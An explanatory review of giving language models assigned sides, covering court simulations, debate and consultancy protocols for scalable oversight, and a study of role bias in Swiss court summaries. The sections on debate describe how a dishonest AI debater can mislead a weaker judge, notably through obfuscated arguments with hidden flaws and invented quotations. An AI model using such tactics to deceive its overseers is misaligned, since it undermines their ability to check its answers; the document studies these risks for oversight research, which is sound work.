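# Assigned advocacy roles in language models: do they bias outputs, and do opposed agents check each other reliably?

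## What it means to give a language model a side

An assigned advocacy role is an instruction that tells a language model to argue for a given side, regardless of what it would otherwise conclude. Language models are the programs that generate text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers assign sides in simulated trials and in tools that argue against a lawyer's draft. AI safety researchers also assign sides to test whether a weak judge can supervise stronger models by listening to them argue. The usual hope is that each side will expose the other's mistakes.

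A developer assigns a language model a side by putting instructions ahead of the case material, and the model writes its answer as a continuation of that text. In the prompt published in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tell the model that it is an expert debater, that another debater will defend the other answer, and that its goal is to persuade the judge. Before each turn, they ask it to argue for a particular answer. The two debaters get nearly identical prompts, so changing the assigned answer is enough to make the model argue the other side. For single advocates with no opponent, Khan and colleagues found it crucial to make the model restate its side in its private notes and remind itself not to concede, which suggests that models don't always follow the bare instruction.

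Since the role sits in the prompt, one model can play claimant, respondent and judge. The developer runs it three times with different opening text and pastes the output of one run into the input of the next. Each run works only from what the developer gives it. A model with a role, a task and often some tools, such as a search engine for statutes, is called an agent. Two opposed agents may well be copies of the same model. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one model, Qwen3.5-27B, for both plaintiff and defendant and a different one, Kimi-K2.5, for the judge. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides and then judged the result in some runs in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024).

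### Where developers use assigned sides

Courtroom simulation is the most literal way of giving a model a side. Zhang, Li and colleagues built SimCourt, described in *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025), which takes a criminal case through the five stages of a Chinese trial. Every agent has the same structure: a profile with its duties, a memory of the trial so far and a strategy. The prosecutor and the defence attorney each prepare an attack and a defence, the defendant prepares only a defence, and the judge prepares an investigation. To build its strategy, each agent searches for similar cases and draws up its own list of relevant legal articles, so it already has its side when it selects the law.

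Chen and colleagues do much the same for civil trials. During the debate stage, each party's agent decides whether it needs legal support and writes its own query to search a library of more than 17,000 provisions. *AgentCourt* (2024) had opposed lawyer agents argue 1,000 simulated civil cases to build up knowledge. *LLM Agents in Law*, a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists other role-based systems, including one for civil mediation and one that models judicial deliberation in India.

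In legal drafting, the opponent tends to be a reviewer. *Solicitor builds AI adversary designed to dismantle legal arguments*, in Legal Futures, describes Opposing Counsel Review, a free set of instructions that lawyers can load into an assistant such as Claude or Gemini. Larissa Meredith-Flister, a London solicitor, wrote it. The lawyer pastes in a draft and answers some questions about it, and the assistant sets out the strongest line of attack, the holes in the evidence and the likely reaction of a sceptical judge. In Meredith-Flister's example, a competition claim rests on a 60% market share, and the assistant would point out that the draft never defined the market. The assistant takes only the opposing side, while the lawyer takes the other and decides which attacks to take seriously.

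### The main setups

Researchers have tried many arrangements of agents. Five of them cover most of the experiments.

| Setup | What happens | Who sees what | Who decides | Does the developer fix a side? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced-side debate | Two agents defend opposite answers | Both see the case material and each other's earlier arguments; the judge sees the arguments and sometimes the material | A judge, human or model | Yes, for both |
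| Consultancy | One agent argues for an answer, and the judge may ask questions | As in debate, but the judge hears no opponent | A judge | Yes in the original form, no in "open" consultancy |
| Open critic | One agent proposes and defends an answer; a second agrees or disagrees | The critic sees the answer before taking a position; the judge sees the answer and both arguments | A judge | No |
| Neutral critic | One agent checks an answer and reports what it finds | The critic sees the answer and usually the reasoning | Whoever receives the report | No |
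| Round-table debate | Several agents answer, read each other's answers and revise | Everyone sees everyone's answers | Usually a vote | No |

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces forced-side debate to a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, and consultancy to Michael and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 as a baseline for debate. Much of such a setup consists of controlling information, as the version by Khan and colleagues shows. Their debaters read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens (word pieces), while the judge sees only the arguments, in which a program marks every quotation that matches the story exactly. Each debater also has a private space for planning. Debaters write 150 words per turn and a lone consultant writes 300, so the judge reads at most 900 words over three rounds either way.

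Kenton and colleagues used this kind of setup for some tasks, but in others, such as mathematics, they let the judge see everything the debaters saw. They also added "open" versions. In open consultancy the agent argues for the answer it prefers, and in open debate one debater argues for its preferred answer while the other must oppose it, so only the second has a forced side. Kenton and colleagues created these versions by selecting, from the forced conversations they already had, those in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. Their "open" consultant had therefore still been told which answer to argue for.

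*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) introduces the open critic, which reads a proposed solution, records "agree" or "disagree", and then argues for that position without being able to switch. Unlike a neutral critic, it has a position to defend, but it chooses that position after seeing the answer. Elasky and colleagues describe it as closer to a verifier than an advocate. The proposer and the critic can both be right, which is impossible in a forced-side debate.

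The only safe way to tell whether a system assigns its agents a side is to read its prompts, because names are a poor guide. Round-table debate, despite its name, assigns no sides. The agents start from their own answers and may abandon them. The "verifier" in *Trust but Verify* (2026) sounds neutral, but its role is "exclusively skeptical". It questions another agent's argument and gives a verdict on it. Since it may still find the argument sufficient, it sits somewhere between a neutral critic and an opponent. The essay-grading system in *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) clearly assigns sides. Its Advocate may discuss only an essay's strengths and its Skeptic only the weaknesses. The Advocate writes without seeing the Skeptic's argument, while the Skeptic reads the Advocate's first.

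### A late machine

In an invented dispute, a manufacturer in Germany sells a packaging machine to a food company in Poland, and the contract gives 1 March as the "expected" delivery date. On 2 March, with the machine still undelivered, the buyer emails a final deadline of 16 March. The machine arrives on 12 April, delayed by a flood that closed a subcontractor's factory. The buyer refuses it the same day, declares the contract over and claims the profit it lost while its production line stood idle. Both countries have joined the Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG) of the United Nations (1980), so it governs the sale unless the parties excluded it.

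A developer gives the file to two agents, one for each party. The buyer's agent cites Articles 33, 49 and 74, and the seller's agent cites 33, 77 and 79.

| Article | What it provides | Who cites it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | The seller must deliver on the date or within the period that the contract fixes, and otherwise within a reasonable time | Both. The buyer treats 1 March as a fixed date; the seller argues that "expected" fixed nothing |
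| 49 | The buyer may end ("avoid") the contract for a fundamental breach, or if the seller fails to deliver within extra time set under Article 47 | The buyer, to get out of the contract |
| 74 | Damages equal the loss, including lost profit, up to what the party in breach foresaw or ought to have foreseen | The buyer, for the idle line |
| 77 | A party relying on a breach must take reasonable steps to limit its loss, or the other side may claim a reduction in damages | The seller, who argues that the buyer could have rented a machine |
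| 79 | A party is not liable for a failure due to an impediment beyond its control that it could not reasonably have foreseen or overcome | The seller, for the flood |
| 47 | The buyer may set an extra period of reasonable length for delivery, and during it may claim damages for delay but use no other remedy | Neither |

Each citation is correct but incomplete. Article 79 protects the seller only against damages, because its fifth paragraph leaves every other right intact. The flood may be a good excuse, though if a subcontractor caused the failure, the subcontractor must meet the same test. Even with a good excuse, the buyer may still be able to end the contract. That depends on Article 49, which has to be read with another article that nobody mentioned.

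According to a 2016 digest of court decisions on the convention by UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, late delivery alone is generally not a fundamental breach. It becomes one when timing is essential, as with seasonal goods. In other cases the buyer must first set extra time and let it run out. The email of 2 March could therefore decide the case if the two weeks it gave were long enough. UNCITRAL's commentary on Article 47 cites a German court that found two weeks too short, and seven weeks reasonable, for delivering three printing machines from Germany to Egypt. Courts have also accepted it when a buyer set too short a deadline but then waited until a reasonable time had passed, and this buyer waited almost six weeks.

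So both sides have a use for Article 47. The email gives the buyer a way out of the contract, and the seller can reply that fourteen days were too few. Partisanship therefore can't explain why both briefs omit the article. A judge who relies on the briefs will miss it too, unless they open Article 49 and follow the cross-reference. Researchers call errors correlated when two agents make the same mistakes more often than expected by chance.

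### What "bias" can mean here

A buyer's agent that leaves out the flood is doing what the developer asked of an advocate, though one might call its brief biased. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had models summarise Swiss court decisions from the viewpoint of different legal roles. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, they point out that partisan reading is a professional norm among lawyers. They prompted the model playing a defence attorney to give the arguments that support the client, then rebut the likely counterarguments. Such selection does little harm as long as the reader knows that the text is a brief and that another one exists.

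Now suppose someone forwards the same brief, unchanged, to the buyer's finance director under the title "Summary of the dispute". The director expects a balanced account and will budget for a win. This is a different problem, and the one that worries Cho and colleagues. The text omits facts that favor the other side but still looks objective. The problem can also arise when the prompt asks for fairness. Their prosecutor prompt follows Swiss law and asks for both incriminating and exculpatory facts, so a one-sided summary is a failure even though a prosecutor is a party to the case. They also expect models to increasingly infer a user's role from earlier conversations and slant summaries without being asked.

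An assigned role does not excuse a false statement. If the seller's agent writes that Article 79 stops the buyer from ending the contract, it is wrong, and a reader can catch the error by opening the convention. Omissions are harder to catch because there is nothing on the page to check, so measuring them requires a list of what could have been included. Cho and colleagues have a model extract the relevant facts from the full decision, label each as favourable or unfavourable to a party, and look for each one in the summary. Their score for favourability bias is the difference between the inclusion rates of favourable and unfavourable facts, and it can be high even if the summary contains no false statements.

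The missing Article 47 doesn't fit any of this well, because nobody asked for the omission and it favours neither party. A score that compares favourable with unfavourable content could be even and still miss it.

### Two kinds of error

When a judge checks an answer, approving a wrong one is a false positive and rejecting a right one is a false negative. "Positive" has different meanings in different tasks. In criminal cases it usually means a guilty verdict, so a false positive means convicting an innocent person. The false guilty rate is the share of innocent cases that a system predicts to be guilty.

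False positives and false negatives are rarely equally harmful. Elasky and colleagues study judges whose verdicts could serve as rewards for training another model. In that setting, a false positive reinforces flawed reasoning, while a false negative only withholds a reward from a good answer.

Plain accuracy hides this. Imagine 100 legal answers, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. A judge who approves everything scores 80% and catches nothing. A more careful judge approves 60 of the 80 right answers and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones, and scores only 75%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving both groups equal weight:

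balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of right answers approved + share of wrong answers rejected)

The judge who approves everything now gets ½ × (100% + 0%) = 50%, the same as random guessing, and the careful judge gets 75%. Elasky and colleagues use a related measure, macro-F1, for the same reason. It is the average of two scores, one for "correct" verdicts and one for "incorrect" verdicts, each lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. They note that judges in consultancy tend to agree with the one agent they hear, and this habit would raise their plain accuracy whenever the agent is mostly right.

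Whether a consultant is assigned its side or chooses it matters when comparing experiments. Khan and colleagues test each consultancy question twice, once with the consultant arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one, then average the results. That amounts to balanced accuracy, and a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%. In the open consultancy of Kenton and colleagues, the consultant chose the right answer on 88% of the questions that came with a source text, so the same judge would score 88% on those questions.

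## Three views of what opposed agents achieve

Researchers disagree about whether and why a pair of opposed agents should be trusted. Some expect opposition to expose mistakes, since each side gains by pointing out the other's. Others doubt that two copies of one model can check each other, because whatever one copy misses, the other will probably miss too. Still others think that assigning sides hardly matters, and that a check works when the checker is good at the task and looks at something new.

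### Why refuting a lie might be easier than telling one

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate game for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, telling the truth is the best strategy, and training the agents against each other should push both towards it.

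Their simplest example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument out of everything that could be said about Alaska and Bali. But if each reply was the best one available, that line is good evidence about all the others. Similarly, an amateur can guess which of two professional Go players is better from the score of a single game.

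Counting prime numbers shows the mechanism more exactly. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. She must say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. Her two figures must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds, they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check the addition in each round and whether the final number is prime.

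Irving and colleagues describe this power using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge working alone can handle only problems that can be solved quickly (P). If an agent supplies an answer with a proof, the judge can handle any problem whose proof can be checked quickly (NP). Each extra round of argument lets the judge handle harder problems. With enough rounds and perfect play, debate reaches PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, and they don't expect trained models to solve all of PSPACE.

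Their own experiment was tiny. The judge was an image classifier that received only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. In the debate version, an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing the pixels. The honest agent won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during the debate. Much of the honest agent's success seems to come from forcing the liar to commit to a claim.

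In the debate proposal by Irving and colleagues, the agents choose what to argue and may even choose the same answer. Irving and colleagues count this as an advantage over courtroom argument, because no agent has the job of fooling the judge. They assigned one agent to be honest and another to lie only in experiments, to test whether honesty wins. Their argument therefore doesn't automatically apply to systems that assign opposing sides, because when a question has one right answer, one agent always has to defend a wrong one.

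The argument also assumes that the judge can settle the last small disagreement and will give up a false belief when shown the flaw, which people often won't. The agents must be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Irving and colleagues suggest running both agents on the same model to achieve this. The agents must also play extremely well. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original framework assumed an honest debater who could carry out a computation with exponentially many steps. Bob, for example, could point to the wrong half of the range only because he could count the primes himself.

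### Flaws that neither side can find

If Bob doesn't have unlimited computing power, Alice has a new way to win. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. Barnes and Christiano, who call these obfuscated arguments in *Debate update*, found the problem while testing the 2018 proposal with human debaters, largely on physics questions. They had already fixed several other problems. For instance, dishonest debaters dodged questions, so the rules made them state their claims in a fixed format. But Barnes and Christiano found no fix for obfuscated arguments.

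They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that its creators designed to be too hard to factor. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and splits this into two claims, that there are none below some number X and that there are none above it. A standard test quickly shows that RSA-2048 is not prime, so the honest debater knows that one of the two claims must be false, but can't reliably say which, because anyone who could do that could factor the number. If the judge inspects a step at random, it will almost certainly be correct.

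Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool anyone for long. They worry more about a method that works on ordinary questions. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong, then argues that it supports the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has many false claims to build on. To the judge, the result looks much like an honest argument that is long and depends on every step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust only arguments that are small enough to search for a flaw or robust enough to hold up despite a few.

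Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, reply by giving the two agents different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and breaks the answer into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true. It doesn't have to find a flaw.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. The two agents then repeat the process on that subclaim.
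4. In the last round, a human judges a claim small enough to check.

In each round, the prover earns points in proportion to the estimator's error. That error is measured against the estimator's next estimates or, at the end, against the human's judgement. The prover loses points if it names the wrong direction.

Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither agent can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover repeats the tactic on that subclaim, the next error is about 1 point. The prover no longer benefits from hiding the flaw from the estimator, because the prover can't find it either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this method works on average against any dishonest prover.

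Under this protocol, honest provers are sure to win only if their argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims produce only small doubts about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, and a lower ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies found effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. By contrast, an argument with 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100, since a 1% doubt about each step can add up to certain failure. The protocol can't distinguish true but unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both.

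That protects the judge, but it doesn't recover the long honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano hoped to save. The guarantees also weaken quickly. With a ρ of 4 and five levels of subclaims, the honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/4,096, while the last round alone can give a reward of up to 1. The upper bound on the estimator's work includes a factor that grows as 8 to the power of the number of subclaims per round, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof is about idealised agents, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to correct the definition of stability in its main theorem after an error in an earlier version. They expect legal arguments to be stable because these combine many pieces of evidence. That seems more plausible for disputes about what happened than for disputes about what a statute requires, where one unmet condition can defeat a claim.

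### Two partisans or one investigator

Economists have a separate case for opposition, based on who finds and reveals evidence. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied a decision maker who gets information from people who have a stake in the outcome and can hide facts but can't falsify them. A shrewd and well-informed decision maker may not need these people to compete. If a car seller refuses to show the service record, the buyer assumes the worst, so a seller with a decent record will show it. A naive buyer knows only what someone tells them, and is better off if another person has a reason to produce the record. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition isn't generally enough for a naive decision maker, but that it can replace shrewdness when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Forced-side debate creates that opposition by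 assigning agents to opposite sides.

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked instead who will bother to look for evidence. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sets out the reasoning. A hypothetical town may widen a road, close it to cars or leave it alone. Evidence of growing traffic favours widening it, and evidence of harmful fumes favours closing it. If the town has both kinds of evidence or neither, it leaves the road alone. Searching for either kind takes €1,000 worth of work and succeeds 30% of the time. The town can't tell how hard anyone searched, so it can tie pay only to the final decision.

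Suppose the town hires one neutral investigator and pays a bonus whenever the road is changed. One search leads to a change 30% of the time. Two searches lead to a change only if exactly one succeeds, which happens 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The second search adds only 12 percentage points because finding both kinds of evidence leaves the road unchanged, just as finding neither does. The bonus must be at least €8,333 to make the second search worthwhile, and the investigator then earns €3,500 on average for €2,000 worth of work. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus would be large enough.

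Now suppose the town hires two advocates and pays each only if their own side wins. The advocate for widening wins when they find evidence and the other advocate doesn't, which happens 21% of the time, so a bonus of €4,762 covers, on average, the €1,000 their work costs. The town gets both searches done for an average of €2,000, even if neither advocate cares about fairness.

The advantage shrinks when evidence arrives gradually. As Beniers and colleagues show, if the advocate for widening finds something early, the other advocate can no longer get the road closed and has no reason to keep looking. The town must then either pay something when the road is left alone or have the advocates work in turn, setting the second one's bonus after seeing what the first found. Working in turn costs less but takes longer or leaves less time for each search.

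Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, found that opposed parties can help even without this problem of effort. In Shin's model, the adversarial procedure works better than having an arbitrator investigate alone, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties.

All this depends on honest evidence and a sensible court. Relying on interested parties works when they would lose more than they gain by misreporting, as Vaccari (2023) notes, and often they wouldn't. Inventing a quotation takes a language model no extra effort, so the program that Khan and colleagues used to mark genuine quotations is very important to their setup. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi modelled a cross-examiner who tries to persuade the court that the other side is hiding something, and found that without safeguards this makes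 the court's decisions worse. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz observe that much of this literature compares ways of producing evidence, with less on how the court uses it.

The theory of advocates is about pay and effort, but a model that only has a role in its prompt is not paid. The incentives could apply to agents that developers train on the judge's decisions. For other agents, the division of labour may still carry over. An agent told to look for both sides may stop once it has a one-sided case, while two agents assigned one side each will at least start two searches.

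### Copies that only look independent

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar idea in software in 1986. Engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. They expected that programs written independently would rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, then ran each version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates.

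Some of the students had made the same logical mistakes without copying from each other, and some inputs were hard. Hard inputs alone can make two agents fail together more often. If two agents each get 10% of cases wrong, independently, both are wrong on 1%. If instead all the errors fall in the hardest fifth of cases, and each agent is independently wrong on half of those, each still gets 10% wrong overall. But both are now wrong on 5% of cases, five times as many as before.

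Language models have much more in common than those students did. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, apply Knight and Leveson's lesson to agents that write software and then test it. If one agent misreads the specification, its program and tests can agree and both be wrong. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if it avoids the same misreading, which it could pick up from the first agent's code. Even an agent that starts fresh may repeat part of the mistake if it runs on the same model, because the two share training data and the resulting habits.

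Kim and Torr (2025) make a related argument about round-table debate in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*. They say that agents with similar architectures or correlated training data reinforce each other's answers, and that a wrong majority can sway the other agents. Forced-side agents can't drift into agreement this way because each has to keep opposing the other, but they can still share premises. For example, the two briefs on the late packaging machine disagreed about almost everything, but both left out Article 47.

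The 2018 argument doesn't really answer this worry, because it is about lies, where one agent says something false and an equally strong opponent knows better. If neither agent knows that a provision matters, neither is lying and the opponent has nothing to expose. The advice to run both sides on the same model makes this worse, because it makes the agents equally strong but also gives them the same gaps in knowledge.

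Defenders of opposition can reasonably reply that a model's output depends heavily on its prompt. Kim and Torr note that the same model can give very different answers when asked for evidence that the flavouring MSG is harmful and then for evidence against that claim. They also list role prompts among the ways to make debating agents more diverse. So two copies with different prompts may behave less alike than two students with the same textbook. Several teams have now measured how far the copies' errors overlap.

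### Competence and new evidence

A third way to catch the missing Article 47 is to use a checker, instead of an opponent, that follows the cross-reference in Article 49. The checker would need the text of the convention and enough legal competence to see why the email of 2 March matters. Telling it to argue for the seller would not improve its access to the text or its legal competence.

Sion and April design their software checks along these lines. Their verifier reads the specification and writes its tests before it sees the code, so the code can't influence what it tests. When it finds a fault, it supplies an input that makes the program fail, which anyone can run. The verifier's reward must not depend on the program passing, but nobody asks it to argue that the program is bad. In a test on three services with 46 planted faults, a verifier with a fresh context found more faults than the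 builder's own tests did, and using a verifier from a different provider found no more than that fresh-context verifier. This counts against the view that shared training data causes most missed errors, at least in software, where running the code supplies evidence that no model had to remember.

Research on people gives another reason to doubt assigned opposition. Committees sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, who must argue against the majority whatever they really think. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. Real dissenters led the others to think more originally and to produce more and better solutions. Devil's advocates did worse, even when the role matched their actual beliefs. Nemeth's group also found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more support for the view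 they already held.

These experiments measured how people think in a group, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a judge will catch more errors. Part of the effect may arise because listeners know the advocate is playing a role and discount what they hear, but a developer can hide the role from a judge. It is also unclear what real disagreement would mean for a language model. The closest example in current systems is probably the open critic of Elasky and colleagues, which reads an answer before deciding whether to oppose it. The fact that it objects therefore carries some information, whereas an assigned opponent would have objected anyway.

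Still, the economists could say that competence and evidence don't appear by themselves, and that a neutral checker who expects the answer to be right may look less hard than an opponent who must find a fault. An assigned opponent may also claim to find a fault when nothing is wrong. Argument can't settle which effect is larger.

### Where the views part

The three views can all be partly right, and a result that supports one of them in software may not hold in law. But they lead to different predictions about what experiments will find. The last question in the table is separate from the others because a judge may ignore a real error that an agent points out.

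| Question | If opposition is a good check | If copies share their errors | If competence and evidence matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an assigned side change which facts and provisions a model selects? | Yes, and each side supplies what the other leaves out | Yes, but both sides leave out some of the same material | Only where the side leads the model to look somewhere new |
| Do models keep to their side? | They must, or the opposition disappears | Keeping to it doesn't remove the shared gaps | They don't need to |
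| Do opposed agents make mistakes on different cases? | Often enough for one to correct the other | Rarely, especially when they run on the same model | It depends on what each agent can look up or run |
| Does an assigned opponent find real errors? | More than a neutral critic does | Not the ones its own model tends to make | No more than an equally able neutral critic, and with more false alarms |
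| Do judges decide better after hearing both sides? | Yes, even if the agents know more than the judge | Not when both sides share a false premise | Only if they can check what the agents tell them |

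## Whether an assigned side changes the facts and legal provisions a model selects

Taking a side quickly changes people's beliefs as well as their arguments. Spamann (2020) tested this in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* with 391 students at two leading American law schools. In groups of three, they held mock Supreme Court arguments about an insider-trading case, *United States v. Newman*. One student argued for the government, one argued for Newman and one played a justice, with roles assigned at random. Most students spent 15 to 30 minutes reading about 1,200 words and ten minutes arguing. The students then predicted anonymously who would win.

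Half of the government's lawyers predicted a government win, compared with 20% of Newman's lawyers and 40% of the justices. Spamann could call this a bias without knowing the right answer, because if two groups make systematically different predictions about the same case, at least one must be wrong. Only the role could explain the difference.

In the last two semesters, half the students first read a reminder to give the opinion of a "neutral, sober observer" in the survey. The gap between the two sides was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 51 of the students who had argued a side saw the reminder, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

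Spamann also reviews earlier experiments by George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and their colleagues, who assigned students to bargain as parties in a dispute about facts. After half an hour of preparation, the students overestimated the strength of their own case, which caused negotiations to break down. In 1997, Babcock's group removed this bias by asking people to write down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. A general appeal to neutrality didn't remove it.

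These experiments measured predictions and bargaining, and they don't show which facts the students would have put in a brief. A developer can also start a fresh run of a model without the assigned role, which isn't possible with a student. But if the developer asks the buyer's agent for an honest forecast at the end of its own brief, the agent is roughly in the position of Spamann's students.

### Swiss judgments, summarised for different readers

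The closest test with language models comes from Cho and colleagues. They had OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court for different legal roles. Half the decisions were in criminal law and half in private law. Each model wrote four summaries per decision, 1,600 in total. For comparison, the researchers used summaries by the legal experts of Swissblawg, a Swiss law blog.

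The prompts, originally in German, differ in more than the role:

| Role | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|
| No role | A summary of the judgment |
| Judge | Impartiality; a summary of the facts, then of the legal arguments |
| Prosecutor | Attention to both incriminating and exculpatory facts; then the same two steps as the judge |
| Defence, plaintiff's or respondent's attorney | The arguments that help the client, then the facts that support those arguments, then a rebuttal of likely counterarguments |

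In a preliminary test, o1 wrote three summaries for each role and case. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, looked for legal points that the blog's summary contained and o1's lacked, then gave a bias score from 0 to 10. In a regression, the judge's summaries had an estimated score of 6.48. The other roles scored higher, by 0.15 for the prosecutor, 0.48 for the defence attorney, 0.50 for the plaintiff's attorney and 0.57 for the respondent's attorney. The standard error of each difference was about 0.06, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Repeated summaries for the same role got similar scores.

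In the main test, GPT-4o and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 labelled each fact as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to the defence in criminal cases and to the plaintiff in private cases, then checked whether the summaries included it. Cho and colleagues did the same for the court's legal reasoning. Summaries written for attorneys generally included fewer facts than those written for a judge or for no role. The roles did not rank consistently on how much of the reasoning their summaries included.

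The table gives the favourability scores (the inclusion rate of favourable items minus that of unfavourable ones) in percentage points. The column headings name the scoring model.

| Summary | Facts, GPT-4o | Facts, DeepSeek | Reasoning, GPT-4o | Reasoning, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Criminal law (+ favours the defence)* | | | | |
| No role | +4.7 | +4.8 | −4.4 | −6.1 |
| Judge | +2.6 | +3.0 | −7.1 | −9.7 |
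| Prosecutor | +0.1 | +1.9 | −9.3 | −10.5 |
| Defence attorney | +1.2 | +4.1 | −2.5 | −3.6 |
| Swissblawg | +1.2 | +4.1 | −3.7 | −6.2 |
| *Private law (+ favours the plaintiff)* | | | | |
| No role | +3.2 | −4.0 | −11.0 | −9.4 |
| Judge | +2.1 | +1.3 | −6.7 | −6.7 |
| Plaintiff's attorney | +2.2 | −1.9 | −3.5 | −4.9 |
| Respondent's attorney | +0.6 | −4.4 | −4.1 | −2.5 |
| Swissblawg | +0.1 | −4.6 | −1.4 | −3.1 |

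Three annotators with Swiss legal training read ten of the cases and nine summaries of each. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. Their agreement on this was moderate in criminal law (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and weaker in private law (0.28). Their ratings of how well each summary covered the facts followed the same pattern as the models' counts. But the confidence interval for their agreement on those ratings ran from −0.22 to 0.90, so ten cases are too few to show that they agreed at all.

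### How much of the difference comes from the role

Cho and colleagues conclude that models select content that suits the assigned role, but the effect on facts is tiny. The gap between opposing sides is 1.1 or 2.2 points in criminal law and 1.6 or 2.5 points in private law, depending on the scoring model. If a decision contained 20 favourable and 20 unfavourable facts, a gap of 2.2 points would be less than half a fact. Changing the scoring model can affect the score more than changing the role. Private-law summaries written with no assigned role score +3.2 when GPT-4o scores them and −4.0 when DeepSeek does.

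The comparison with neutral summaries supports the conclusion even less. In criminal law, summaries written without an assigned role favour the defence more than the simulated defence attorney's summaries do. Summaries by the experts at Swissblawg, who had no client, have exactly the same fact scores as the simulated defence attorney's.

In the reasoning scores for criminal law, the defence summaries score almost 7 points higher than the prosecutor's with both scoring models, which is the clearest sign of a role effect in the table. Nothing similar shows up in private law, where DeepSeek's scores even differ in the opposite direction from what a role effect would produce. Nearly all summaries lean against the defence or the plaintiff on reasoning, perhaps because those parties lost more often. The prosecution won 57% of the criminal cases and the respondent's side won 64% of the private ones,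 and a good summary has to explain those outcomes.

A bigger problem is that the experiment changes the task along with the role, so it can't separate their effects. The model is asked for the facts when it plays the judge, but when it plays the defence attorney it is asked for arguments and then only for the facts that support them. If it follows that prompt exactly, it will leave facts out. The preliminary scores fall into the same two groups as the prompts. Prosecutors score close to judges and have the same two steps in their prompts, while all three kinds of attorney share a different template. The wording of the steps would explain this grouping just as well as the difference between institutional and adversarial roles, which is the explanation Cho and colleagues give.

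Another weakness of the preliminary test is that the prompt told o3-mini the second summary was "tailored to support" a particular kind of lawyer, which may have made it more likely to report bias. The half-point difference is also small next to the judge's score of 6.48, which is mostly due to any two summaries of a long decision leaving out different things.

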